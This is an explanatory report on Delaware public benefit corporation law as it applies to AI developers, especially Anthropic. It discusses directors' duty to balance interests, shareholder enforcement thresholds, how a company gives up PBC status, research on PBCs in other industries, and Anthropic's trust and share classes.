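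Cook left open how closely courts should review a PBC board that gives up control of the company. In a conventional sale, courts apply "enhanced scrutiny", asking whether the directors acted reasonably. This is stricter than the business judgment rule, but courts still may not substitute their own preferences for the board's. Cook suggested that a version for PBCs might ask whether the directors' balancing was within a reasonable range. Courts could instead check whether the board obtained enough total value and let it decide how to divide that value between shareholders and the public, a possibility Cook cited from a 2014 article by Frederick Alexander and colleagues.

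The judge did not need to settle this question because the safe harbor protected the committee. The shareholders accepted that the committee's members were disinterested, and they did not claim gross negligence, the serious carelessness that a plaintiff must show under the business judgment rule. Their complaint concerned only the search for a better deal, which affects only shareholders' financial interests. They also argued that the committee had done no balancing at all, but they raised this too late and offered no facts to support it.

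The last part of the safe harbor, about what a person of sound judgment would approve, was very easy to satisfy. Cook treated it as a test for waste, which requires that a company "get nothing whatsoever for what it gave", and MPower had received the cash it urgently needed. Cook dismissed the claims against the committee, and therefore also the claim that the two firms had helped its members breach their duties. The law firm Sidley, in *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), notes that the safe harbor can protect the other side of a deal in this way because it treats the directors as having fulfilled their duties.

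The ruling gives PBC directors considerable freedom, but it does not show that they will use it to benefit the public. Nobody had accused MPower's board of neglecting students. When shareholders objected that the price was too low, PBC status helped the directors defend a deal that gave two investors control. The Delaware Supreme Court could also rule differently in a later case.

Cook wrote in the opinion that shareholders who accuse PBC directors of failing to inform themselves must address "the three interests" that section 365(a) lists. This could mean that shareholders must show a failure on all three, in which case directors who studied the finances carefully but never looked at a safety test might still count as informed. But Cook was dealing with a complaint about money alone, and another judge might decide that ignoring any one of the interests is enough to lose the safe harbor.

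### A 30-day delay under the safe harbor

Suppose the staff who test a new model ask a PBC's board for another 30 days. On the figures used earlier, the delay would cost shareholders $550 million and save them an expected $250 million, but it would save society as a whole an expected $2.5 billion. The directors read the test results, question the staff and hear from the finance chief. No director has a conflicting personal interest.

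If the directors choose to wait, a shareholder might complain that they gave up a net $300 million. But the directors knew the cost and accepted it to protect other people, as section 365(a) allows, and the company gets better information about its model in return. A sensible person could agree with that decision, so the safe harbor protects the directors.

The safe harbor also protects directors if they launch the model immediately. They might believe that the safeguards are good enough, that the model will speed up medical research, or that customers would otherwise move to a competitor with weaker precautions. The company would receive revenue, so the decision would not be corporate waste. A shareholder could show that waiting was ten times better for society than for investors and still lose, because the safe harbor does not depend on which choice was better.

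The table compares how the law would probably treat a conventional board and a PBC's board that are both informed and disinterested.

| Decision | Conventional corporation | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a launch, expecting shareholders to gain in the long run | Permitted | Permitted |
| Delay a launch, openly expecting shareholders to lose overall | Doubtful | Permitted |
| Launch immediately after considering the risks | Permitted | Permitted |
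| Sell to a lower cash bidder that promises more testing | Not permitted | Probably permitted, though courts may review it more closely |

PBC status adds options in the second and fourth rows, but in no row does it require the safer choice.

A launch could fall outside the safe harbor if the directors approved it without asking whether the tests were complete, or if a director stood to receive a personal payment when the model went on sale. A court could then examine the decision more closely, though this would not prove a breach of duty. A director does not have a conflict just because an investor chose them. Cook makes this point about Tilden Park's two directors, and it would also apply to a director chosen by an AI developer's investors.

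The balancing requirement also does not excuse breaking the law. Laster explains that a Delaware director cannot act loyally while knowingly causing a company to break the law for profit. The ordinary rules of Delaware's corporation law apply to PBCs unless the PBC provisions change them. If a statute required a safety test before release, a board could not skip it on the grounds that the public would benefit from having the model sooner. A legal requirement to test would limit the board much more than the balancing requirement does.

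Section 365 also covers only directors, although a chief executive or another officer may decide when to launch a model. Officers also have fiduciary duties, and they may have to follow the board's instructions even when they disagree. The board could therefore order a delay, but it would have to know of a reason to consider one.

### How the duty could still affect decisions

A legal duty can influence directors even if a court would rarely punish them for breaching it. On a conventional board, a director who worries about harm to the public has to explain why that harm would eventually cost shareholders money. A PBC director can raise the harm as a reason in itself, and colleagues cannot dismiss it as outside their job. This could affect the board's decision when its members are divided or the financial case for waiting is weak.

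The duty also gives directors a reason to keep records. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe section 365(b) as a "statutory business judgment rule" and advise boards to show in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. The law firm Cooley expects shareholders to demand board records before they sue, because Cook criticized MPower's shareholders for not doing so. Cooley also recommends a precise public benefit in the charter, because a vague one makes it harder to show whose interests the directors considered. An AI developer following this advice would have someone present the test results to the board and would record why the directors found them good enough.

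A PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years, which could reinforce the directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit. The Delaware Code requires the report to include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, facts about the results and an assessment of the company's success. A developer could set an objective of finishing certain tests before every release and would then have to tell shareholders how often it had failed to do so. But the board chooses the objectives and standards, and a developer can release several models between reports.

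Directors can also use the duty to defend a delayed launch to investors, who bought shares in a company whose board must consider more than profit. A PBC's board can admit that investors may not gain from the delay, whereas a conventional board has to persuade them that they eventually will. The duty does not make the delay any less expensive, because investors who object can still sell their shares.

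These effects are plausible, but the law firms' recommendations are not evidence that PBC boards make different decisions. MPower's committee won its case without having to show that it had discussed students' interests. Cooley points out that the company won because the shareholders had not properly alleged a failure to balance, and that nothing in the record showed any balancing had taken place. Cook thought a court might find bad faith if directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the interests, although another part of section 365 restricts such claims. Careful minutes would protect a board against that accusation whether it had decided to wait or to launch.

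## Who can enforce the duty and how a company can give up the status

Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue a Delaware PBC's directors for failing to balance profit and public benefit. If they win, they will probably get a court order and no money. Shareholders can also vote to give up PBC status. Since 2020, Delaware has required only a simple majority, unless the company's charter requires a larger one.

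### Why the public cannot sue

Someone injured by an AI model may be able to sue the company, for example for negligence, but section 365(b) bars them from suing the directors for balancing competing interests badly. The same rule applies to customers, safety researchers, campaign groups and employees unless they own shares. Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, but only Anthropic's shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty.

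A state attorney general can act for a charity's beneficiaries, but the PBC provisions of the Delaware Code give the attorney general no such role. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of any corporation that abuses its corporate powers, but that would be a disproportionate way to get another month of testing. Attorneys general can also use consumer protection law against a company that misleads the public about its safety tests, whether or not it is a PBC.

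The attorneys general of California and Delaware have more influence over OpenAI than over Anthropic, because a nonprofit controls OpenAI and because OpenAI made commitments to them when it restructured. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent.

### How many shares a plaintiff needs

Under Section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold is the lower one for any listed company worth more than $100 million.

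Anthropic's listing therefore changed who could sue. The company's last private valuation, in May 2026, was $965 billion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026), and its offer price of $83 a share valued it at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). OpenAI has not listed, but *Company Structure and Mandate* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake after the October 2025 restructuring at about $130 billion. That stake was 26% of the shares, so the whole company was worth roughly $500 billion.

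| | Value of the company | Minimum holding to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic before listing (May 2026) | $965 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic at its offer price (November 2026) | $1.5 trillion | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares |
| OpenAI, unlisted (October 2025) | $500 billion | $10 billion |

When Anthropic went public, the value of the minimum shareholding needed to enforce the duty fell by a factor of nearly 10,000. Without the special rule for listed companies, it would have risen to about $30 billion. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, and at that opening price about 18,000 shares met the minimum.

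Before the listing, Amazon and Google each held far more than 2% of Anthropic, but few other shareholders could have sued alone. Now almost any investment fund that owns the shares can sue alone, and smaller shareholders can combine their holdings. For example, a hundred people with $20,000 each would qualify. Section 367 counts outstanding shares and does not explicitly require that they carry votes.

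Many of Anthropic's employees probably also qualify, since their average holding is about $44 million. Some of them run the safety tests and would know better than any fund manager whether the board had ignored a bad result. But they would have to sue their own employer, and options or share awards they do not yet own would not count toward the minimum.

Plaintiffs must also meet the usual conditions for a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. They must have owned shares when the board made the decision they object to, so a campaign group could not buy $2 million of stock the day after a launch and sue over the launch. Before suing, plaintiffs must ask the board to bring the case itself or show why asking would be pointless.

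The 2013 act that created the form, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, said that holders of 2% "may maintain a derivative lawsuit", which arguably let smaller shareholders sue in some other way. Since 2020, the minimum has applied to every type of suit to enforce the balancing requirement.

### Whether shareholders would sue for more testing

A shareholder with $2 million in Anthropic who sued for a delay and won would lose only about $400, their share of the net $300 million that waiting costs shareholders in the 30-day example. The legal fees would be far greater, and the safe harbor makes defeat likely. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages would have little reason to take the case.

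Most people and funds that can afford the minimum stake bought their shares to make money. The shareholders in the MPower case, for example, sued mainly over the price of a deal. Section 367 also lets investors sue if they think the board is testing too much. A fund that wanted faster launches could argue that the directors had neglected shareholders' financial interest, though the directors could invoke the same safe harbor.

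A wealthy shareholder who cares about AI safety is a more plausible plaintiff. They could hold $2 million of shares for years, waiting for a decision worth challenging, and treat the legal fees as a donation. Anthropic's listing made this possible, but the plaintiff would still have to overcome the safe harbor.

### What a court could order

Shareholders usually cannot recover damages from directors. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a charter free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and most large companies' charters do so. Such a clause cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith. A shareholder seeking damages would therefore want to argue that directors who ignored the public benefit acted in bad faith.

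Under section 365(c), unless a director has a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of the damages clause, and it does not stop the company from covering the director's legal costs. The 2013 act required a PBC to write this protection into its charter. Since the 2020 amendments, directors have had it unless the charter removes it.

Owning shares does not usually count as a conflict of interest, so directors who are large shareholders normally keep this protection too. Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, are directors and could vote for a launch that raised the value of their own shares.

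A judge could still declare that the board had breached its duty, order it to reconsider with the test results in front of it, or block a launch until it had done so. Blocking a launch would require a plaintiff who knew about the problem in time, but outsiders usually first see a model's test results in the system card, on the day of release. After release, a court could in theory order the company to withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it could not recall a model that the company had published for anyone to download.

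Shareholders can also sue directors on grounds that do not depend on PBC status. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sue its directors after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, and the court treated such a failure as bad faith, which can lead to damages. A shareholder might make a similar claim against an AI developer whose board had no way of learning about dangerous test results. The 2% rule should not apply, because the claim would be about oversight. A board that received regular safety reports and launched anyway would be much harder to sue in this way.

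### Reports on the public benefit

Shareholders can hardly tell whether the board balanced anything without some account of what it did. Section 366 requires a statement every two years that covers both the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But a board that had never made safety testing one of its objectives could satisfy the section without mentioning safety tests.

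A company can share the statement only with its shareholders unless its charter or bylaws require publication. A private company with a few dozen investors could keep it secret, but a listed company could not do so for long, because anyone can buy its shares.

Anthropic has published such a report and says it will do so every year, twice as often as the statute requires. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures progress toward the purpose in the company's charter under five "pillars" and closes with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The first pillar is for the technical problems of AI safety to be solved, which the company's web page on the report, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, describes as being able to develop and deploy powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms". The second is for AI developers everywhere to follow safe practices enforced by regulation.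 The other three cover democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits widely.

Safety testing contributes to the first two pillars, but all five describe how the world should turn out, so a shareholder could not use them to judge whether Anthropic had cut a test short before a launch. Ortutay reports that experts say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

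In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work". The first examples are benefits that people have already gained from using Claude, including faster reports on an Ebola outbreak and the discovery of more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. These belong in a report on public benefit, but they are also arguments for releasing models sooner. A board could cite them to justify a quick launch without mentioning profit.

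OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so on a plain reading of section 366, it does not have to send shareholders its first statement until October 2027.

### Stricter rules in other states

Delaware deliberately chose a light version of the form. B Lab, the nonprofit that certifies B Corps, had drafted a model benefit corporation law and was lobbying states to adopt it. *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (Alexander, 2016) describes the response in Delaware, where Alexander chaired the committee of lawyers that recommends changes to corporation law. The committee's first reaction was "far from positive". Its members thought regulation was a better way to protect society, and that a broader duty would give managers too much discretion, which they could abuse to fight off takeovers. The governor and secretary of state encouraged the committee to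 look again. Alexander, who had been a skeptic, helped draft the PBC statute and later became head of legal policy at B Lab.

Delaware's statute differs from the model law in several ways. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) calls the statute's provisions "less onerous" and notes that companies can choose whether to get an outside evaluation and whether to appoint a director or officer responsible for the benefit.

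Nevada's law is closer to the model. The Nevada Revised Statutes require a benefit corporation to report every year and post its reports on its website. The board must also give its opinion on whether the company failed in any material respect to pursue its public benefit, according to the statutes' *Annual benefit report* (2019). *Nevada*, Unit of Impact's guide to the reporting rules, adds that the company must explain how it chose the outside standard used for the report and describe anything that hindered it from creating a benefit.

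Nevada also has a special type of lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding. It covers a company's failure to pursue its public benefit, a breach of duty by a director or officer, and a missing annual report (Nevada Revised Statutes, *"Benefit enforcement proceeding" defined*).

| | Delaware PBC | Nevada benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the benefit | At least every two years | Every year |
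| Who receives it | Shareholders | Shareholders and the public |
| Outside standard | Optional | Required |
| Whose breach of the benefit rules can lead to a suit | Directors | Directors and officers |
| Special suit over a missing report | No | Yes |

A duty that covers officers could matter a great deal for an AI developer, since a chief executive may approve a launch without taking it to the board. An annual report would also come out while people were still using the models it described. But Nevada lets a company leave "proprietary information" out of the public version, and a developer could classify many test results as proprietary.

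The model law does not let the general public sue, but a company's charter can name other people who may sue to enforce the duty, so a developer could give that right to a safety research group. In Delaware, section 367 limits suits over the balancing duty to shareholders, so a company that wanted an outside enforcer would have to give it shares or a separate contract. The agreement behind Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, has its own enforcement rules.

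### How a Delaware company leaves the form

To stop being a PBC, a company removes the public benefit from its charter or merges into a company that has none. The 2013 act required approval for this from two-thirds of the shares in each class, including classes that normally had no vote. Becoming a PBC required approval from 90% of each class, though Delaware later lowered that to two-thirds.

Both requirements ended on 16 July 2020. A company can now convert in either direction with the approval of a majority of its outstanding shares (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020), and the change also covers conversion by merger, according to Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Will Make It Easier*. The amendments took effect as soon as the governor signed them, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations*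 (2020). The amendments also ended the right of some shareholders who opposed a conversion to sell their shares at a fair price set by a court.

Under the 2013 act, a company with 60 voting shares and 40 non-voting shares could give up the status only if holders of at least 40 voting shares and 27 non-voting shares approved. Today, if its charter adds no further requirements, the ordinary rule for changing a charter applies. The board proposes the change, and holders of 31 voting shares, less than a third of all its shares, can approve it.

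The lower voting threshold probably led more companies to become PBCs, since investors accept a commitment more readily if they can get out of it. But it also makes PBC status weaker protection against those investors. If they decided safety testing was too expensive, they would need fewer votes to release the board from its duty to the public.

Ordinary investors could not end Anthropic's public benefit status alone. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a company organized by its seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Under the default rule, the founders could therefore approve or block an exit from the status without any other shareholder's support. The board would have to propose the exit first, and the trust elects most of the board. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic must give the trust notice of actions that could significantly alter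 the company.

A charter can make it harder to give up the status by restoring the two-thirds vote, requiring 90%, or creating a special share whose holder must consent. Under Delaware law, shareholders can remove a supermajority clause only by the same supermajority, so they cannot remove it with a smaller vote and then give up the status. A special share held by someone with no financial stake is probably stronger protection, since even unanimous investors could not override it.

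A company can also remain a PBC but change its stated public benefit. The 2013 act required two-thirds of each class of stock to approve this too, but a simple majority is now enough. A developer could replace "responsible" development of AI with rapid development for everyone's benefit, which would give its directors a legal reason to launch sooner.

While the company is still a PBC, its directors must balance all three interests when they decide whether to propose giving up the status. The safe harbor would presumably protect that decision like any other. Once the change took effect, the directors would no longer have a duty to the old public benefit.

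### How xAI dropped its benefit status

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, gave up its benefit corporation status in Nevada, which has the stricter type of law. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI incorporated there as an ordinary for-profit company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation the next month, with the stated purpose "to create a material positive impact on society and the environment". It amended its charter to end the status in May 2024.

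Nevada Revised Statutes' *Termination of status as benefit corporation* (2019) requires a special shareholder vote for a company to give up its benefit corporation status. The model law sets the threshold for that vote at two-thirds of each class. Such a vote can protect minority shareholders from a change they dislike, but it does little for the public when a founder and the main investors agree.

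Records filed with Nevada's secretary of state showed that xAI had given up its public benefit status, but the press did not report this until August 2025. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, relaying CNBC's report, says the company would no longer have the same social and environmental obligations. Those obligations included the annual public report, so giving up the status also ended the main source from which outsiders might have learned how xAI was pursuing its public benefit.

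When xAI sued OpenAI in November 2024, six months after dropping its benefit corporation status, it still described itself in court papers as a Nevada benefit corporation. It did so again in May 2025. The error could have been a lawyer's oversight, but nobody corrected it publicly for months, even though the parties were disputing OpenAI's own public mission.

If Anthropic were a listed company, American securities rules would require it to publish any proposal to drop its PBC status before the change took effect, even if the founders had enough votes to approve it alone.

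## What is known about public benefit corporations outside AI

Delaware law gives a PBC's directors wide discretion, so the effect of PBC status depends heavily on how they use it. Research on other industries shows that investors are willing to fund PBCs. There is much less evidence on how these companies treat their public benefit, and no study has measured whether PBC status changes a decision that would cost shareholders a lot of money.

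### Who invests in PBCs

*Delaware Public Benefit Corporations 90 Days Out* (Plerhoples, 2014) reports that 55 companies became Delaware PBCs in the first three months after the law took effect in 2013. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) counts more than 6,000 by the end of 2024. PBCs account for about 1% of the corporations formed in Delaware since 2013. New registrations peaked at about 700 in 2020 and had fallen to about 400 by 2023.

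Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy*, studied early-stage investment in PBCs, most of it venture capital. Using Delaware's full list of PBCs, they found 295 that had raised money between 2013 and 2019, for a total of over $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds. Ten companies received more than half of the money. Nine of the ten investors whose rounds had the largest totals were ordinary profit-seeking firms, such as Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz.

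The PBCs raised less per round than other companies with the same investors, and the gap was widest at the later stages.

| Funding stage | Median round, PBCs | Median round, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Seed (the first substantial round) | $1.6 million | $1.8 million |
| Early-stage venture capital | $4.5 million | $7.1 million |
| Later-stage venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

Investors may have put less money into PBCs because the form was new and they wanted to limit their risk, though Dorff and colleagues say other explanations are possible. The gap seems to have closed. Chen and Mezzanotti found that the average venture deal was worth $20.3 million for PBCs and $18.8 million for other companies. Their data include deals from 2020 and 2021 and a wider comparison group, which may explain the different result.

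PBCs were also more likely to raise venture capital at all. Among companies formed in Delaware between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other companies. The difference remained when Chen and Mezzanotti compared companies in the same industry and state. However, they had to use a language model to infer many companies' industries from their names, and it was right only 72% of the time.

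Chen and Mezzanotti examined whether investors dislike PBC status but accept it to get into promising companies. Of 372 companies that had raised venture capital and converted to PBC status, nearly 80% converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later, when their investors could usually have blocked the change.

Some of these investors care about the public benefit itself. A venture firm became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after it raised a fund with social goals. More than 20 states have limited how public pension funds, which supply much of the money for venture capital, can consider such goals. After a state imposed these limits, PBCs' share of its venture deals fell by 0.9 percentage points, a large drop relative to the average share of 1.2%. Investors' support for a public benefit can therefore weaken when the politics around it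 change.

Other investors seem to expect the public benefit to cost them little. Even when Chen and Mezzanotti left out deals involving specialist social investors, PBCs still raised venture capital more often. Dorff and colleagues suggest that profit-seeking investors accept the form because good young companies are scarce and many social benefits are cheap to provide. Shareholders also keep the same powers as in a conventional corporation. Investors who accept a PBC for these reasons could object if the benefit became expensive.

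### Whether companies report on their benefit

Most early benefit corporations did not produce the reports they were required to. In July 2014, Murray (*An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, 2015) looked for reports from 123 companies formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Twenty-three had closed or merged, and only eight of the remaining 100 had produced a report. Murray had expected between 30% and 60% to comply.

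Murray searched the websites of 76 active companies for reports and wrote to the 24 that had no website. Only two replied, and both said they had no report. Excluding the 22 that did not reply would raise the reporting rate only to about 10%. One company said it was still in a pilot phase without revenue, but the law makes no exception for that.

Murray attributes the low reporting rate partly to weak enforcement and to small companies' limited resources. Some owners may not have known about the duty to report. In New Hampshire, several companies became benefit corporations by choosing the wrong option on a form, according to NH Business Review's *B Corp's paperwork puzzle*. One of them, the game developer Tabletop Tycoon, had used a lawyer to file its papers. Similar mistakes in the states Murray studied would have lowered the reporting rate.

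These figures are more than a decade old and come from states with stricter reporting rules than Delaware's. Researchers cannot easily repeat the count for Delaware, where a PBC need not publish its report. A large company with a legal department is much less likely to forget a report, and Anthropic has published one. The study is better evidence that nobody was enforcing the rule than of how a large AI developer would behave.

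### What listed PBCs write into their charters

In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) read the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, leaving out one shell company. Dammann then compared 17 of them with 340 conventional corporations of similar size that had been public for the same length of time.

Only four of the 19 charters required more than a simple majority of shareholders to drop PBC status or change the stated benefit. Yet 13 of the other 15 companies required more than a simple majority to change different parts of their charters, so they were familiar with this kind of protection. None of the 19 made it easier for shareholders to sue over the benefit, for example by promising to pay their legal costs.

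PBCs' boards were also no better protected from shareholders than other boards. Dammann looked for six kinds of protection, such as electing only some of the directors each year. PBCs had 5.06 of the six on average, and conventional corporations had 5.00. But nine of the 19 PBCs had shares with different voting rights, which can let founders keep control after selling most of the company and protect the public benefit for as long as they care about it.

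Without such protection, the more profit a PBC gives up, the more attractive it becomes as a takeover target. Dammann explains that a buyer could acquire control, end the PBC status, stop spending on the public benefit and resell the company at a higher price. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general votes, so a buyer would need at least some of the founders to agree.

Inexperience may explain some of the weak charters. Companies whose law firms had worked on more PBCs were more likely to include provisions that strengthened their commitment. Dammann therefore advises lawmakers against tightening the rules while companies are still learning to use the form.

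### How Veeva's shareholders voted

Veeva Systems, a software company whose customers include Moderna and Pfizer, listed its shares in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. It was the first listed company to convert, according to *Can capitalism change if company charters stay the same* (2021), and the large fund managers BlackRock and State Street supported the change. Veeva announced that more than 99% of the shareholder vote was in favor, according to National Law Review's *Public Benefit Corporations are Going Public*.

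This result seems to conflict with Ortutay's report that shareholders generally do not favor the form, but Veeva's founder and chief executive, Peter Gassner, had not asked shareholders to accept lower profits. In a letter before the vote, which ImpactAlpha quotes, he wrote that the company's commitment to customers, employees and doing the right thing "enhances our ability to create shareholder value". The share price had risen 14-fold since the company went public. The vote shows that investors will accept PBC status from a successful company that presents it as good business. Veeva's shareholders might have voted differently on a plan to give up a tenth of the company's revenue.

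No published study appears to measure how share prices react when a listed company becomes a PBC. Dammann found only three such conversions by the end of 2023, and in one of them the company became a subsidiary of another listed PBC. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the new status from other influences on the share price.

The closest evidence concerns a public pledge that 181 chief executives signed in 2019. The statement, by the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies' leaders, promised to "deliver value to all" of the groups their companies affect. *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation* (Glambosky, Jory and Ngo, 2023) studied 163 listed companies whose leaders had signed and found that investors reacted positively. But the pledge did not change anyone's legal duties, so investors could welcome it without expecting to lose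 money.

### Benefits that help a company sell its product

Many well-known PBCs have chosen public benefits that also attract customers. Vital Farms sells eggs and butter, and its stated benefits include the ethical treatment of animals. Coursera sells online courses and aims to reduce barriers to education. Allbirds built its shoe brand on natural and renewable materials, and its chief executive called PBC status "a win-win for shareholders and for the environment".

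Other public benefits cost companies less than they seem to. The eyewear company Warby Parker, which had not yet become a PBC when Dorff and colleagues wrote about it, gives away a pair of glasses for every pair it sells, but the donated glasses are much cheaper than the ones in its shops.

As Dammann points out, companies do not need the PBC form when serving the public also makes money. Vital Farms and Allbirds may have faced hard choices between the two, but these examples do not show what either board would give up. MPower, one of the companies Dorff and colleagues studied, is not a clear example either, because its shareholders sued over the price of a deal.

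Listed companies also seem to have had little reason to drop the status. Chen and Mezzanotti found that no venture-backed PBC had converted back to a conventional corporation before or around its public offering. This suggests PBC status did not stop these companies from selling shares to the public. The finding is weaker evidence of commitment to a public benefit, because a company can easily keep a status that places little burden on it.

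### Why comparing PBCs with other companies can mislead

Legal scholars disagree about whether public benefit corporation status changes what boards do. *Can Entity Law Cure* (2025) argues that the statutes let directors choose whether to follow their consciences, while creating a "false impression of reform". *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that boards that take the balancing duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision. Both could be right, since conscientious boards may use the duty well while others ignore it.

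Comparing PBCs with other companies would not settle this, because founders choose the form. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 founders would delay a risky product under any legal form, and the other 800 would not. If half of the cautious founders and 5% of the others chose PBC status, there would be 140 PBCs and 860 conventional companies. Of the PBCs, 100 (71%) would delay, compared with 100 (12%) of the conventional companies, even though the legal form had not changed any founder's decision.

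The best available evidence that PBCs behave differently from other companies has a selection problem. Chen and Mezzanotti found that PBCs were more likely than other companies to file patents for environmental technology, although they were no more likely to file patents in general. PBC status might have encouraged this research, but founders who already planned to work on clean technology might also have been more likely to choose PBC status. Chen and Mezzanotti conclude that whether PBCs deliver on their social commitments "remains open".

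Comparing a company before and after it converts to a public benefit corporation would remove some differences between founders. But a company may convert because its leaders have already decided to change course, or because a new investor has arrived. A better study would use a legal change that affected companies whether or not they wanted it.

Chen and Mezzanotti cite a 2025 study by Bennett, Stulz and Wang of what happened after Nevada gave managers of ordinary corporations more freedom to pursue goals other than shareholders' returns. Governance weakened at the affected listed companies, and they invested less. This suggests that managers who answer less to shareholders do not necessarily run a company better. But Nevada only permitted managers to consider other goals, whereas directors of a Delaware PBC have a duty to balance such goals against shareholders' interests, so the results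 might differ for PBCs.

### What carries over to AI developers

PBC status did not prevent Anthropic's record share sale, which fits the evidence that investors funded PBCs in many industries. But Anthropic raised more than 30 times as much in its public offering as all 295 companies in the study by Dorff and colleagues raised combined in seven years. Lemonade, an insurer that donates part of its revenue to social causes, raised the most of any company in that study, at about $480 million. On the assumptions used earlier, a 30-day delay to a new Anthropic model would cost more than Lemonade raised.

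Customers can see that a shoe is made of wool, and some will pay extra for it, but they can hardly see an extra month of safety testing, especially if it prevents a disaster they never hear about. An AI developer may gain some business from a reputation for safety, but it would probably recover less of the cost of a delay than Allbirds could recover of the cost of better materials.

A useful study for AI would follow boards that had to choose between a large, certain loss of revenue and a smaller risk to the public, and would compare PBCs with conventional corporations run by similar people. No such study exists in any industry, and one would be hard to do in AI because there are so few leading developers. In the meantime, Dammann's findings suggest examining the rules a developer has added for choosing and removing directors. PBCs differed widely in how firmly their charters protected the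 public benefit, so these rules are better evidence of a developer's commitment than its PBC status.

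## Anthropic's trust, founders' share and release decisions

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders own most of the company but have little say over who runs it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders hold a special share that controls the vote for the other three. Outside investors therefore cannot vote in a board that would cut testing short, unless the founders are divided or most of them have left. The structure protects testing much less when the founders want to release a model, because the chief executive and one other officer make most release decisions.

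### Why Anthropic added to its PBC status

In an ordinary PBC, shareholders elect the board, so directors who repeatedly delayed models could lose their seats to candidates who promised faster launches. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it gave a similar reason for creating it, arguing that PBC status does not make directors accountable to the public.

Anthropic's outside lawyers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describe the new body as a purpose trust. An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, so the agreement that creates it has to name someone who can enforce it.

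The trustees gained their power in stages that depended on dates and how much money Anthropic had raised. According to Zinner, they have had the right to elect four directors since February 2026.

Each of the 1.127 billion shares that Anthropic sold in its public offering carries a vote (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic issued the founders' share just before the sale so that the buyers could not outvote the founders. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL).

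Founders of technology companies often keep control this way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's trust is more unusual.

### The five classes of shares

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
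|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

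The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, apart from the trust's four seats. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Together, the seven own roughly 9% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, but this would not reduce their control, because the Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote regardless of how many other shares the founders own or how many Class A shares the company issues.

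The founders can use this power only if most of them agree on how to cast the Class F vote. Otherwise, it follows the split among Class A shares. If the founders deadlocked over a board candidate favored by 60% of Class A votes, the Class F vote would also divide 60 to 40, and the candidate would win. A serious disagreement among the founders about safety could therefore let investors decide who fills up to three seats.

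The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then control the general vote. The board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so investors might need several elections to replace the directors they choose. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

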